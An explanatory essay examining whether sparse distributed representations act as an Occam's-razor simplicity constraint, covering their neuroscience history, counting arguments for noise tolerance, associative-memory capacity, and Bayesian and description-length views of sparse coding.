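# Sparse distributed representations and generalisation: does keeping few units active act as a simplicity constraint?

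## What sparse distributed representations are, and the argument about generalisation

A sparse distributed representation (SDR) is a code in which each input activates a small set of units in a large population, and the set as a whole represents the input. The units can be neurons in a brain or the numbers in one layer of an artificial neural network. The idea comes from neuroscience, where recordings suggest that only a small share of cortical neurons fires strongly at any moment, and engineers have since used it in memory models and machine-learning systems. Advocates value SDRs mostly because they tolerate noise. A more ambitious argument is that limiting the number of active units also works like Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations when both fit the facts. On this view, a system that can use only a few units per input finds simple solutions, which generalise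 to new cases.

### One example in three codes

Suppose 40 units, each either on or off, have to represent a cat, a dog, a truck and other things. In a local code, each item has its own unit, much as each letter has its own key on a computer keyboard. In a dense code, about half the units are active for each item, as in ASCII, the binary code that computers use for text. Both examples come from *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002). A sparse distributed representation (SDR) lies between these two codes.

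| Code | Cat | Dog | Truck | Activity level | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | 1/40 (2.5%) | 40 |
| Dense | all odd-numbered units | units 1 to 20 | units 11 to 30 | 20/40 (50%) | about 138 billion |
| SDR | units 3, 11, 24, 38 | units 3, 11, 24, 30 | units 7, 16, 29, 35 | 4/40 (10%) | 91,390 |

If k out of n units are active for one input, the activity level is k/n. Ten per cent is high by the standards of people who build such systems. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, give typical sizes of 1,024 to 65,536 units with 10 to 40 of them active, a level between 0.05% and 2%. With 40 active units out of 2,048, there are about 2.37 × 10^84 possible codes, which is far fewer than a dense code would allow but still more than any system could use.

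The overlap of two codes is the number of active units they share. In the dense code above, every pair of items shares ten units, so the cat is no closer to the dog than to the truck. In the SDR, the cat shares three units with the dog and none with the truck. A system that compares codes also needs a threshold, the least overlap that counts as a match. With a threshold of three, a cat code that has lost one of its four units still matches the stored cat code. An unrelated pattern that reaches the threshold produces a false match, and the frequency of false matches depends on n, k and the threshold.

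At that same threshold, the dog also matches the stored cat. This is useful if something learned about cats should apply to dogs, but an error if the system has to tell them apart. The two match because the table gives them similar codes, not because the codes are sparse. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that assigning sparse codes at random might give similar items quite dissimilar codes, with no guarantee of sensible generalisation. In his earlier article, Földiák rates generalisation as absent in local codes and good in both sparse and dense ones. He sees the advantages of sparse over dense codes as faster learning, larger memory capacity and less unwanted interference between items.

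### Three things called sparsity

An SDR has activation sparsity, meaning that few units are active for any one input, though different inputs may use different units. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives the example of a brain that encodes a picture of a lion with 10 neurons out of 10,000. A picture of a truck could use 10 others. Artificial networks commonly impose this sparsity with the k-winners (or top-k) rule, which keeps the k most active units of a layer and sets the rest to zero. Over many inputs, such a layer may well use all its units.

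A network has weight sparsity when most of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, are zero. The same weights are zero for every input. The language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) were trained with most of their weights forced to zero, to make their circuits small enough for people to read. In those models, raising weight sparsity also made the activations sparser in the residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to.

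A sparse hypothesis is a function whose output depends on only a few features across all inputs. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate it with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. A learner has to predict whether a gem is green (1) or blue (0) from two features: the time t, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. All its examples date from before some time T. The rule f(t, e) = e fits every example, but so does a rule that outputs e before T and 1 − e afterwards, which predicts that later emeralds will be blue and later sapphires green. The first rule uses only e, while the second uses both e and t, so a learner that prefers sparse hypotheses chooses the first.

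A code can easily have one of these properties without the others. In the local code for 40 items, only one unit is active at a time, which is as sparse as activity can get. But if 20 of the items are animals, a rule that separates animals from objects depends on 20 units. In a dense code where half the units are active for every input, the same rule needs only one unit if that unit happens to be on for animals and off for everything else.

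Writers on the subject switch between these senses. The essay *Learning in Brains and Machines (2)* starts from the neuroscience of sparse neural activity and lists regularisation (a constraint or penalty in training meant to improve performance on unseen data) among the benefits of sparsity. But it then derives a penalty on a model's parameters, which concerns weight sparsity.

### Four things called generalisation

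Generalisation usually means accuracy on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs from one collection can tell cats from dogs in other photographs from that collection. The classic theorems of the 1980s cover this kind of generalisation, which is called in-distribution generalisation.

People also say that a system generalises when it handles randomly corrupted inputs, such as a photograph with speckled pixels or a code with some of its active units missing. This sense is closest to the matching rule above. Ahmad and Hawkins note that with 40 active units and a threshold of 20, a code still matches its original after noise changes half of its active units.

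Inputs altered by an adversary are a harder test than random noise, because the adversary searches for the small change that does the most damage. Random noise rarely produces that change, so a system can tolerate a lot of noise and still fail on adversarial inputs.

The last kind is out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning accuracy on cases drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cat and dog pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may have learned a rule that does so when the pixel is red but swaps the two labels when it is yellow. Both rules are correct on every picture with a red pixel, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. More pictures with a red pixel would not distinguish the rules, so something other than fit to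 the data has to favour the right one.

### From Barlow to Numenta

In 1972, the British vision neuroscientist Horace Barlow set out five "dogmas" about neurons and perception, which are reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The second says that the sensory system is organised to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The fourth says that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as what a word denotes.

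Barlow later wrote, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), that he had made too much of compression and of economy in neuron numbers. The two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons, so the brain is hardly saving on neurons. He now thought that the brain needs codes with little overlap between inputs it must distinguish, because otherwise it cannot accurately count how often each input occurs. He added that overlap does no harm where an action learned for one input also suits the other.

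Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory (1988) models how a brain might find the stored memory that best matches an imperfect cue. As Bricken summarises it, each neuron has an address in a high-dimensional space. To store a pattern, the system writes it into all the neurons whose addresses lie within a set distance of the pattern. To recall one, it reads only from the neurons near the cue and returns the pattern that occurs most often among them. A somewhat wrong cue still reaches many of the right neurons.

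*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) also uses the phrase "sparse distributed", in comparing two strategies for vision. A compact code describes images with fewer cells, while a sparse distributed code keeps the number of dimensions the same. In a sparse distributed code, all cells are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, but each has a low chance of responding to any one image. Field tested filters on 55 natural scenes and found that their responses were most sharply peaked, his sign of a sparse code, when their bandwidths were like those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

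Two years later Bruno Olshausen and Field made this into a learning procedure. Földiák and Endres describe its objective as combining high sparseness with low reconstruction error. The procedure searches for a set of image elements such that adding a few of them together reproduces any patch of a natural image. The elements it finds resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (the small patterns of light to which those cells respond). The term "sparse coding" now often refers to this method of combining a few elements from a larger learned dictionary.

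Jeff Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad combined these ideas at Numenta, a company that builds algorithms modelled on the neocortex. SDRs are the basic data structure of Numenta's theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory. In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016), Ahmad and Hawkins applied the matching rule to single neurons. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. A short stretch of dendrite counts as recognising a pattern when enough of its synapses are active at once, even if they connect to only a small sample of the pattern's cells.

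### The argument in three steps

The argument about generalisation runs as follows.

1. Matching on a few active units is robust to noise. A damaged code still overlaps its stored version, and unrelated codes hardly ever overlap enough to match.
2. Having few active units makes a representation, or the hypothesis built on it, simple.
3. Simple hypotheses that fit the known cases generalise to new ones.

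Ahmad and Hawkins assert step 1 and derive it mathematically, assuming that neural activity is random and uncorrelated. They count Kanerva, and Olshausen and Field, among their predecessors. Their 2015 paper calls operations on SDRs central to generalisation in Numenta's algorithms, but the properties they derive there concern capacity and noise, not simplicity.

Step 2 has two versions, one about the representation and one about the hypothesis. For the first, Földiák and Endres remark that a record listing only the active units has a short average description length (roughly, the number of bits needed to write it down). The post *Interpretability as compression* applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input through a layer with few active units. It treats Occam's razor as a preference for the explanation with the shorter description. For the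 second version, the nearest support comes from Aaronson and colleagues, who take dependence on few features as one way to make Occam's razor precise. They mean the features that the rule uses across all inputs, and make no claim about how many units are active for a single input.

Step 3 has the widest support, for reasons unrelated to sparse activity. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of it for test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, provided the two distributions roughly agree on the features that the true and learned rules use. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, link the success of very large networks to their architecture's bias towards simple functions. Such explanations assume that the processes generating real-world data are themselves simple, as Teney (2025) points out in *Do We Always Need the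 Simplicity Bias*.

The full argument combines claims by different people. *Thinking Required* (2015) comes fairly close to it, crediting SDRs with both resistance to noise and a mechanism for generalisation and prediction outside the familiar domain, but it omits step 2, about simplicity. Bricken likewise writes that sparse methods can improve generalisation and robustness, and cites experiments in support. Step 2 matters because the terms change there. It is the only link between step 1, which is about activation sparsity and corrupted inputs, and step 3, which is about simple hypotheses and new cases, possibly from a changed distribution.

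Brains might also keep few neurons active for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Nerve impulses use energy, and Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, call metabolic efficiency the "canonical answer" to why brains are sparse. Another explanation is memory capacity. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, found that sparse codes let some associative memories store more patterns, and Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, proved a similar result for networks with sparse target layers. Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, gave four reasons for sparse coding, and generalisation was not among them. The reasons were that it increases storage capacity, saves energy, makes the structure of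 natural signals explicit, and makes read-out easier at later stages of processing.

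## Counting arguments: why matching a few active units tolerates noise

Step 1 of the argument, that a damaged code still matches its original while unrelated codes do not, rests on counting. In the 40-unit example, the cat's code is units 3, 11, 24 and 38. Of the 91,390 possible codes, only the cat's own shares all four units with it. Another 144 codes share exactly three, because there are 4 ways to choose three of the cat's units and 36 choices for the remaining unit. If a match requires at least three shared units, a random code therefore matches the cat's with probability 145/91,390, or about 1 in 630. Lowering the threshold to two adds another 3,780 matching codes and raises the probability to about 1 in 23.

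### From overlap sets to error rates

Ahmad and Hawkins generalise this count in their 2016 paper on neurons. Their detector is a stretch of dendrite with s synapses, each from a different cell in a population of n cells, and its threshold is θ active synapses. The overlap set for a number b contains every pattern of k active cells that activates exactly b of the synapses. Its size is

C(s, b) × C(n − s, k − b),

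where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The first factor counts the ways to choose b of the cells that connect to the dendrite, and the second counts the ways to place the other k − b active cells elsewhere in the population. A false match needs an overlap of θ or more, so its probability for a random pattern is

P(false match) = Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, k − b) / C(n, k), summed over b = θ, …, s.

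In the paper's main example, 300 of 10,000 cells are active at a time. A dendrite has synapses from 30 of the 300 cells in the pattern it should detect, and it responds when at least 12 of those synapses are active. In an unrelated random pattern, each synapse has a 3% chance of receiving input, so on average only 0.9 of the 30 are active. The formula puts the probability of a false match at about 2.3 in 10^11. The paper gives "one in 10^12", which is about 23 times too low, but the corrected probability is still easily small enough for the argument to hold.

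The opposite error is a false negative, or missed match, where noise damages the right pattern so badly that the dendrite fails to respond. Suppose that noise silences v of the k active cells. The dendrite can afford to lose s − θ of its inputs, here 18, so it cannot miss the pattern if v is 18 or less. For larger v, the calculation counts the ways to spread v losses over k cells:

P(missed match) = Σ C(s, b) × C(k − s, v − b) / C(k, v), summed over b = s − θ + 1, …, s.

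If 60 of the 300 cells fall silent, the dendrite loses 6 inputs on average, and it misses the pattern only if it loses at least 19. The probability of that is about 4 in 10^8, consistent with the paper's "smaller than one in 10^7".

Ahmad and Hawkins also tested the formulas by drawing random patterns, with 100 million draws per setting for false matches. The observed rates were virtually the same as the predicted ones. They could only do this for small codes with fairly high error rates, because estimating a rate of one in 10^12 takes at least 10^13 draws.

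The threshold sets the balance between the two errors. A low threshold tolerates more damage but accepts more unrelated patterns, and whether any setting keeps both errors low depends on the size of the code. The 2015 paper by Ahmad and Hawkins gives these rates for a detector that stores all the active units:

| Units | Active units | Threshold | Active units that can go missing | Probability of a false match |
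|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 160 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 14,587 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 in 10^14 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1 in 10^22 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 4 in 10^31 |

These rates are so low that a system can use many detectors at once. If it stores M patterns, each on its own stretch of dendrite, the chance that a random input triggers at least one is at most M times the chance for a single pattern. If the dendrites in the main example use a threshold of 15, a million of them together produce a false match about once in a billion random inputs.

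The formula can also be compared with measurements from real dendrites. Ahmad and Hawkins varied the population from 10,000 to 200,000 cells, the activity level from 0.5% to 3% and the number of synapses from 20 to 50, and found that thresholds of 9 or more kept the median error low. They put the best range at 9 to 20, which fits well with the 8 to 20 active synapses that trigger a response in experiments. However, only the lower end of their range comes from the formula. They chose the upper end because they judged that, beyond 20, the further drop in errors doesn't justify the energy that more synapses would use.

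### Storing part of a pattern, or several patterns at once

The dendrite in the main example has synapses from only a tenth of the pattern's active cells. This subsampling works because the false-match rate depends on the number of synapses, the threshold and the activity level, and hardly at all on how much of the pattern the sample leaves out. In the 2015 paper, a detector stores 20 of the 40 active units in a 2,048-unit code and needs 10 of them to match. It makes a false match less than once in 10^12 tries, though its threshold is only a quarter of the full pattern. Subsampling is much less reliable in small codes. A detector that stores four of eight active units out of 1,024 and needs two to match has a false-match rate of 1 in 3,142. For large sparse populations, Ahmad and Hawkins find that 20 to 25 synapses are often enough for an error rate below 1 in 10^10, even when the threshold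 is half the number of synapses.

Subsampling lets a brain cell recognise a pattern spread over hundreds of other cells without a connection to each of them. It also saves memory in software, which can store a short list of unit numbers for each pattern.

A detector can also store several patterns in one code by switching on every unit that is active in any of them. Ahmad and Hawkins call this the union property. In the 40-unit example, the union of cat, dog and truck has nine active units (3, 7, 11, 16, 24, 29, 30, 35 and 38). The system accepts an item as a member of the set if all the item's active units are in the union. Members always pass, but patterns that mix parts of several members also pass, because 126 different codes fit inside those nine units and only three of them are members.

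For larger codes the error is easy to calculate. After the system has combined M random patterns, each with k of n units active, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − k/n)^M. A random new pattern passes only if all its k units are on, which has probability

P(false match) = [1 − (1 − k/n)^M]^k.

This is the same calculation that computer scientists use for Bloom filters, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. With 20 of 1,024 units active, a union of 20 patterns has about a third of its units on and gives a false match once in 5.5 billion tries. With 40 patterns, the rate is about 5 in a million. With 100 patterns, 86% of the units are on and 1 random pattern in 20 gives a false match. Allowing for noise reduces how many patterns a union can reliably hold. If the system accepts 16 matching units instead of requiring all 20, the false-match rate for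 a union of 20 patterns rises to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Unions let Numenta's algorithms hold several predictions about the next input at once. Ahmad and Hawkins think real dendrites may use them too, since a single stretch of dendrite can carry hundreds of synapses that probably belong to different patterns. In their example, 100 of 20,000 cells are active at a time, and one dendrite stores ten patterns with 25 synapses each. With a threshold of 15 active synapses, it responds to fewer than one random pattern in 10^11.

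### How much of this is due to sparsity?

The SDRs in these examples are both sparse and very long, and length alone could explain much of their robustness. A page on Numenta's forum, *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, contrasts SDRs with the eight-bit ASCII code, in which flipping a single bit turns one character into another. But ASCII is short as well as dense, and it assigns a character to most combinations of bits, so a damaged code is usually another valid one.

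In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) make a fairer comparison, using sparse and dense patterns of the same length. The stored prototype has 24 active units, and a pattern matches if it shares at least 12 of them. With n = 1,000 units, a random pattern with 24 active units has a probability of about 3 in 10^15 of matching. If half of the random pattern's units are active instead, the probability is about 0.58, however large n becomes. They conclude that robust matching needs both sparsity and a large number of units (high dimension).

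The figure of 0.58 comes from the choice of threshold, though. A half-active pattern includes each of the prototype's 24 units with probability 1/2, so it includes 12 on average, which is exactly the threshold. Any detector fails if its threshold equals the overlap expected by chance. So the comparison shows that a detector tuned for sparse input fails on dense input, not that dense codes tolerate noise badly.

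With a suitable threshold, dense codes tolerate noise very well, entirely because of their high dimension. *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics* (2026) notes that the number of places where two random binary vectors differ follows a binomial distribution centred on half their length. For vectors of 1,000 bits, this means an average of 500 differences, with a standard deviation of about 16. A copy of a stored vector with 20% of its bits flipped differs from the original in only 200 places, about 19 standard deviations below the average for random vectors. If the system accepts anything with up to 350 differences, a random vector passes less than once in 10^21 tries.

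The dense code also withstands a kind of noise that would severely degrade a sparse one. When advocates say that an SDR tolerates 50% noise, they mean 50% of its active units. In a code with 20 of 1,024 units active, replacing half of the active units with inactive ones changes 20 bits, or 2% of the total. If noise flipped 20% of all the bits instead, about 200 inactive units would switch on, while only about 16 of the original 20 would stay on. At a threshold of 12, the detector would miss about 1% of stored patterns and accept roughly 1 in 5,000 unrelated patterns with the same noise. The robustness of an SDR therefore depends on inactive units rarely switching on by mistake. The k-winners rule keeps the total number of active units fixed, which is an advantage of systems that use it.

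The counting argument also doesn't favour the fewest active units. In the table above, going from 4 active units out of 1,024 to 20, with the threshold at half in both cases, cuts the false-match rate from 1 in 14,587 to 9 in 10^14. With 100 active units, almost 10% of the total, and a threshold of 50, the formula gives less than 1 in 10^28. That activity level is five times the top of the range Numenta typically uses. If noise tolerance were all that mattered, and the detector could connect to every active unit, these codes should be less sparse than they are.

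Sparsity helps when a detector has few connections. In the main example, 30 synapses were enough to recognise a pattern that had lost 20% of its active cells. With a half-active code, the detector would need a few hundred synapses to reach similar error rates, because a random pattern activates half of them. Sparsity helps even more with unions. The union of ten random half-active vectors of 1,000 bits leaves only about one bit inactive, so most random vectors pass the test for membership. The union of ten SDRs with 20 of 1,024 units active leaves more than 80% of the units inactive.

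### Kanerva's memory

Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory shows how the two ingredients can work together. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) uses dense inputs, with addresses and data words of 1,000 bits, about half of them ones. "Sparse" refers to the storage locations. The memory has only a million of them, scattered at random among 2^1,000 possible addresses, so an address in use almost never coincides with a location.

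An address activates the locations that differ from it in at most 447 bits. Only about 445 of the million locations are this close, because 447 is more than three standard deviations below the 500 bits expected between two random addresses. Each location has one counter for each bit of a word. To store a word, the memory raises the active locations' counters for each bit that is 1 and lowers them for each bit that is 0. To read a word, it adds up the active locations' counters for each bit and returns 1 wherever the total is positive.

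Suppose the memory holds 10,000 words and the cue is the exact address of one of them. All 445 copies of that word contribute to the totals. Each other word has only 0.2 copies in the active locations on average, so the other words contribute about 2,000 copies in total, but these mostly cancel out because the words are unrelated. On Kanerva's formula, the signal from the right word is about eight standard deviations of this background noise, so an error in any one bit is extremely unlikely.

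The set of active locations is also an SDR, with an activity level of about 0.04%. *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) describes the design as storing dense addresses in sparse, high-dimensional form. Because the addresses have many dimensions, a noisy address stays much closer to the right one than to any other. Because the layer of locations is sparse, dissimilar addresses activate almost separate sets of locations, so the stored words interfere little with each other.

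But this sparse layer doesn't make each counter store more. Kanerva cites a comparison by James Keeler, who found the same capacity per counter as in a Hopfield network, a standard memory model in which every unit connects to every other and patterns are dense. The sparse layer does let a designer double the number of stored words by doubling the number of locations, whereas a Hopfield network can store more patterns only if the patterns get longer. The million-location memory holds about 96,000 words if one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable, but Kanerva advises storing far fewer (1% to 5% of the number of locations) so that noisy cues also work.

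### Storage capacity

Another memory, the associative net, gains capacity directly from sparse patterns. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) described it in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, which argued that simpler devices could improve on the hologram as a model of associative memory. The net is a grid of on/off switches, one wherever an input line crosses an output line. To store a pair of patterns, the net turns on each switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. When the input pattern returns, an output line fires only if every active input line reaches it through a switch that is on.

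Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, sets out how much such a net can hold. Take N input lines and N output lines, with M of each active in a pattern. After the net has stored R random pairs, the fraction of switches that are on is

p = 1 − exp(−R × M²/N²).

The correct output lines always fire. Any other line fires by accident with probability p^M, so the net produces about one wrong output per recall when N × p^M = 1. Each stored output pattern is worth roughly M × log2 N bits. Together, these three relations give a total of

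N² × ln(1/(1 − p)) × log2(1/p) bits,

which is largest when half the switches are on. The net then stores 0.693 bits per switch, and the condition N × p^M = 1 becomes M = log2 N. A net with a million output lines therefore works best with about 20 active input lines. Unlike the noise argument, this calculation does single out a very low activity level as the best one.

The number of stored patterns overstates the sparse memory's advantage, because each sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one. With 1,024 lines on each side and 10 of them active, the formula gives about 7,300 pairs, while Kanerva quotes a capacity of 0.15N for a Hopfield network, or about 150 patterns at the same size. But a random dense pattern contains 1,024 bits of information, while a pattern with 10 active lines contains only about 78. The sparse memory therefore stores almost fifty times as many patterns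 but less than four times as much information.

Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, prove capacity results of this kind for networks whose N neurons connect to each other. With about log N neurons active per pattern (natural logarithm), the Willshaw model and two related ones can store a number of patterns proportional to N²/(log N)², compared with N/(2 log N) for the standard Hopfield network. For a million neurons, the limiting formulas give about 2.4 billion sparse patterns in the Willshaw model and 36,000 dense patterns in the Hopfield network.

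Tolerating noise reduces this capacity. For one version of the Willshaw model, Gripon and colleagues find the exact limit on the number of patterns that the network can complete in one step when some of their active neurons are missing. If half are missing, the limit falls to about a third of its value for intact patterns. Willshaw likewise reports that a net needs more active lines and must store substantially fewer pairs to handle defective inputs or damaged switches. Gripon and colleagues also prove that once the number of patterns passes about 2 × N²/(log N)² × log log N, the Willshaw network almost certainly treats a random pattern as a stored one, the same effect that overloading has in a union.

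Capacity depends on the learning rule as well as on sparsity. Gripon and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of Hopfield networks with units that take the values −1 and +1, where capacity falls when one value becomes rare. The large gains in capacity appear when inactive units count as 0. Sacramento and Wichert (2012, *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*) found that, for the simpler task of telling familiar patterns from new ones, very large networks with Willshaw's rule keep a useful capacity only if activity stays very low.

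### Assumptions behind the proofs

All these results assume that the stored patterns are random. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) repeats the derivation of Willshaw's 69% partly to draw attention to this assumption, and *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) describes the assumption of uniform random data as a restriction on where Kanerva's model applies. If all patterns in the main example took their 300 active cells from the same 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, the activity level would still be 3%, but a random pattern would activate nine of the dendrite's 30 synapses on average. The probability of a false match would rise from 2 in 10^11 to about 0.16.

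Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that error rates rise as the distribution of codes becomes less uniform, and that a few units can come to dominate a network with the k-winners rule. Their remedy, boosting, favours units that haven't been active recently. For brains, Ahmad and Hawkins cite recordings that show low correlations between neurons, even those that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field. They believe sparse codes are robust enough to work without complete independence, but leave the mathematics of other distributions to future work.

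The formulas also assume that a unit is either on or off. In 2016, Ahmad and Hawkins argued that graded values could in theory only add to the power of binary codes. But with real-valued codes, the match score is the sum of the products of corresponding values, so one very large value can push an unrelated pattern over the threshold. In later simulations by Ahmad and Scheinkman, when the stored weights and the inputs were on similar scales, false matches became exponentially rarer as the number of units grew, just as with binary codes. When the inputs were much larger than the weights, they became much more frequent.

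A further assumption is that noise acts on the code itself, but in practice it often enters earlier, in the image or sound from which the system computes the code. Numenta's systems compute it with a procedure called spatial pooling, in which each column counts how many of its connections the input activates and the k columns with the highest counts win. Noise in the input changes these counts, so columns near the cut-off can lose their place to others. Ahmad and Hawkins plot the counts for one representative set of parameters and infer that a little input noise would change only a minority of the winners, but they give no bound. If an altered input replaces 25 of the 40 winners, the overlap falls to 15 and the code fails a threshold of 20, however rare false matches are. An adversary could look for inputs where many columns are near the cut-off. Experiments are needed to measure how much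 input noise such systems tolerate, and Ahmad and Scheinkman ran some on images and spoken words.

Even if all these assumptions hold, recognising a stored pattern isn't the same as generalising to a new one. When 40 of 2,048 units are active, two unrelated codes share fewer than one unit on average, so a new dog with a random code would almost certainly fail to match the known dogs. As Földiák and Endres pointed out, sparseness alone doesn't give similar things similar codes. That depends on the encoder, which turns inputs into codes. Numenta's forum page assumes a suitable encoder, since it describes each bit as having a meaning and shared bits as a sign of similarity. But codes that overlap because their meanings are related aren't independent, so the error rates calculated for random codes don't apply to them.

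One of Kanerva's demonstrations goes somewhat beyond recognition, though only to a simple kind of generalisation. He stored nine noisy versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise, and used a tenth noisy version as the cue. The memory returned a much cleaner circle, and when he used that as the next cue, it returned an almost perfect one, which he had never stored. The memory had in effect averaged the noisy versions. This worked because the errors in the nine versions were independent and cancelled out, and because the first cue was another noisy copy of the same picture.

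Willshaw's thesis also notes that if two input patterns both make an output line of the associative net fire, so does any third pattern made up entirely of units from those two. In the 40-unit example, a net that has learned to respond "animal" to the cat and the dog must give the same response to the pattern of units 3, 24, 30 and 38. Whether this is a correct generalisation to a fox or a false match to a teapot depends on what the encoder uses those units to represent, which the counting arguments leave out.

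## Sparse activity as Occam's razor: priors and description length

The counting arguments take what each unit represents as given. Sparse coding, a method Olshausen and Field published in 1996, learns this from data and provides the clearest mathematical link between sparse activity and simplicity. In *Visual Systems*, lecture notes for a neuroscience course, Olshausen (2001) listed sparse coding under Ockham's razor, which he translated into information theory as choosing the representation that needs the fewest bits. Arguments for this from probabilities and from code lengths lead to almost the same formula.

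### A prior that expects few causes

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, model a small patch of an image as a sum of learned elements plus noise:

x = As + ε.

Here x lists the pixel values, the columns of A are the dictionary elements, s gives the strength of each element in this patch, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the dictionary has more elements than the patch has dimensions, infinitely many combinations reproduce the patch equally well. Choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit to the data, which is the usual situation for applying Occam's razor.

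In the Bayesian version, a prior decides. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the strengths given the patch is proportional to P(x | s) × P(s). Because the noise is Gaussian, the first factor is proportional to exp(−|x − As|²/2σ²). For the second, Lewicki and Olshausen use a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−θ Σ|sᵢ|), which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable strengths are those that minimise

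|x − As|²/2σ² + θ Σ|sᵢ|.

This is the sparse coding objective. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty proportional to the total absolute strength of all the elements.

The penalty makes elements that would explain only a little of the patch inactive. Suppose a single element has length one and, without the penalty, would fit the patch best with a positive strength c. With the penalty, its best strength is c − θσ², or zero if that is negative. A Gaussian prior instead penalises squared strengths, which shrinks the element's strength by a constant factor but never to zero.

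Under a Laplace prior, most causes are weak rather than absent. Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, each cause is absent with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its strength can be anything within a set range. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) derives the penalty that follows from such a prior, which is a fixed amount for every active cause. If 40 of 2,048 units are typically active, the prior odds against any given unit being active are about 50 to 1. Ignoring the description length of its strength, one more active unit is worthwhile only if it makes the data at least 50 times more probable. This is probably the best case for calling sparse activity a form of Occam's razor, since each extra cause must improve the fit enough to offset its penalty.

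The prior also assumes that each image is made of a few elements. If that were false, the prior would select bad explanations. The prior came after the method, when Olshausen (1996), in *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes*, showed that the algorithm he and Field had already published could be interpreted in terms of maximum likelihood.

### Naming 40 units in 280 bits

An event with probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits to record in an efficient code, so a prior over patterns of activity also determines how many bits each pattern takes. There are about 2.37 × 10^84 ways to choose 40 active units out of 2,048, and specifying one of them takes log2 of that number, or about 280 bits. That is about a seventh of the 2,048 bits that an unrestricted binary code needs, with one bit for each unit.

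A system with only 280 bits still has plenty of room to memorise its data, because giving each of a trillion training images its own code takes only 40 bits. The small capacity therefore doesn't by itself force the system to find patterns. *SOSAE* (2025), which introduces a type of sparse autoencoder, nevertheless describes sparsity as limiting the network's ability to memorise and forcing it to learn critical features.

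A short code doesn't have to be sparse either. A system with about 280 units, half of them active at a time, can represent roughly as many inputs as the sparse system with 2,048. In 2001, Barlow made a similar point against his own earlier theory, writing that codes which remove redundancy typically have many neurons active at once, all with high and nearly equal frequencies. He still saw a reason to keep few neurons active, because a neuron that rarely fires conveys more when it does. An active unit conveys about 5.7 bits when 2% of units are active, compared with one bit when half are. However, this doesn't make the whole code shorter than a dense code for the same inputs.

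The saving also depends on the data. Lewicki and Olshausen start from Shannon's result that a code designed for the wrong probabilities wastes bits on average. For example, a code designed for 2,048 units that are each active 2% of the time needs about 5,800 bits for a pattern in which half of them are active, almost three times as many as the unrestricted code. Sparsity does seem to be a good assumption for natural images, since Lewicki and Olshausen found that their learned dictionaries coded them more efficiently than standard Fourier and wavelet ones.

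### The dictionary has a length too

A list of active units is useless to someone who doesn't know what the units represent. The minimum description length principle therefore counts two parts, the model and the data encoded with its help. For sparse coding, the model is the dictionary, and the total for a set of inputs is

bits for the dictionary + Σ (bits for the active units, their strengths and the remaining error), summed over the inputs.

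Sparse activity shortens the second part of the description. Adding elements to the dictionary lengthens the first part, and naming each active unit also takes slightly more bits because there are more units to choose from. The sparse coding objective penalises activity and error but not the dictionary, so learning can reduce the penalty by shifting some of the activity into the dictionary. In a simple case from Olshausen's notes, an element doubles in size and its activity halves, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty. Without a limit on their size, the elements would keep growing, so the algorithm rescales them after every step.

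A lookup table shows the same gap on a larger scale. Suppose each of 2,048 training images has its own unit, whose dictionary element is a complete copy of the image. Every training image then activates one unit, the fewest possible, and naming that unit takes only 11 bits and gives a perfect reconstruction. But if each image takes 80,000 bits, so does its copy in the dictionary, and the full description is 11 bits per image longer than the raw data.

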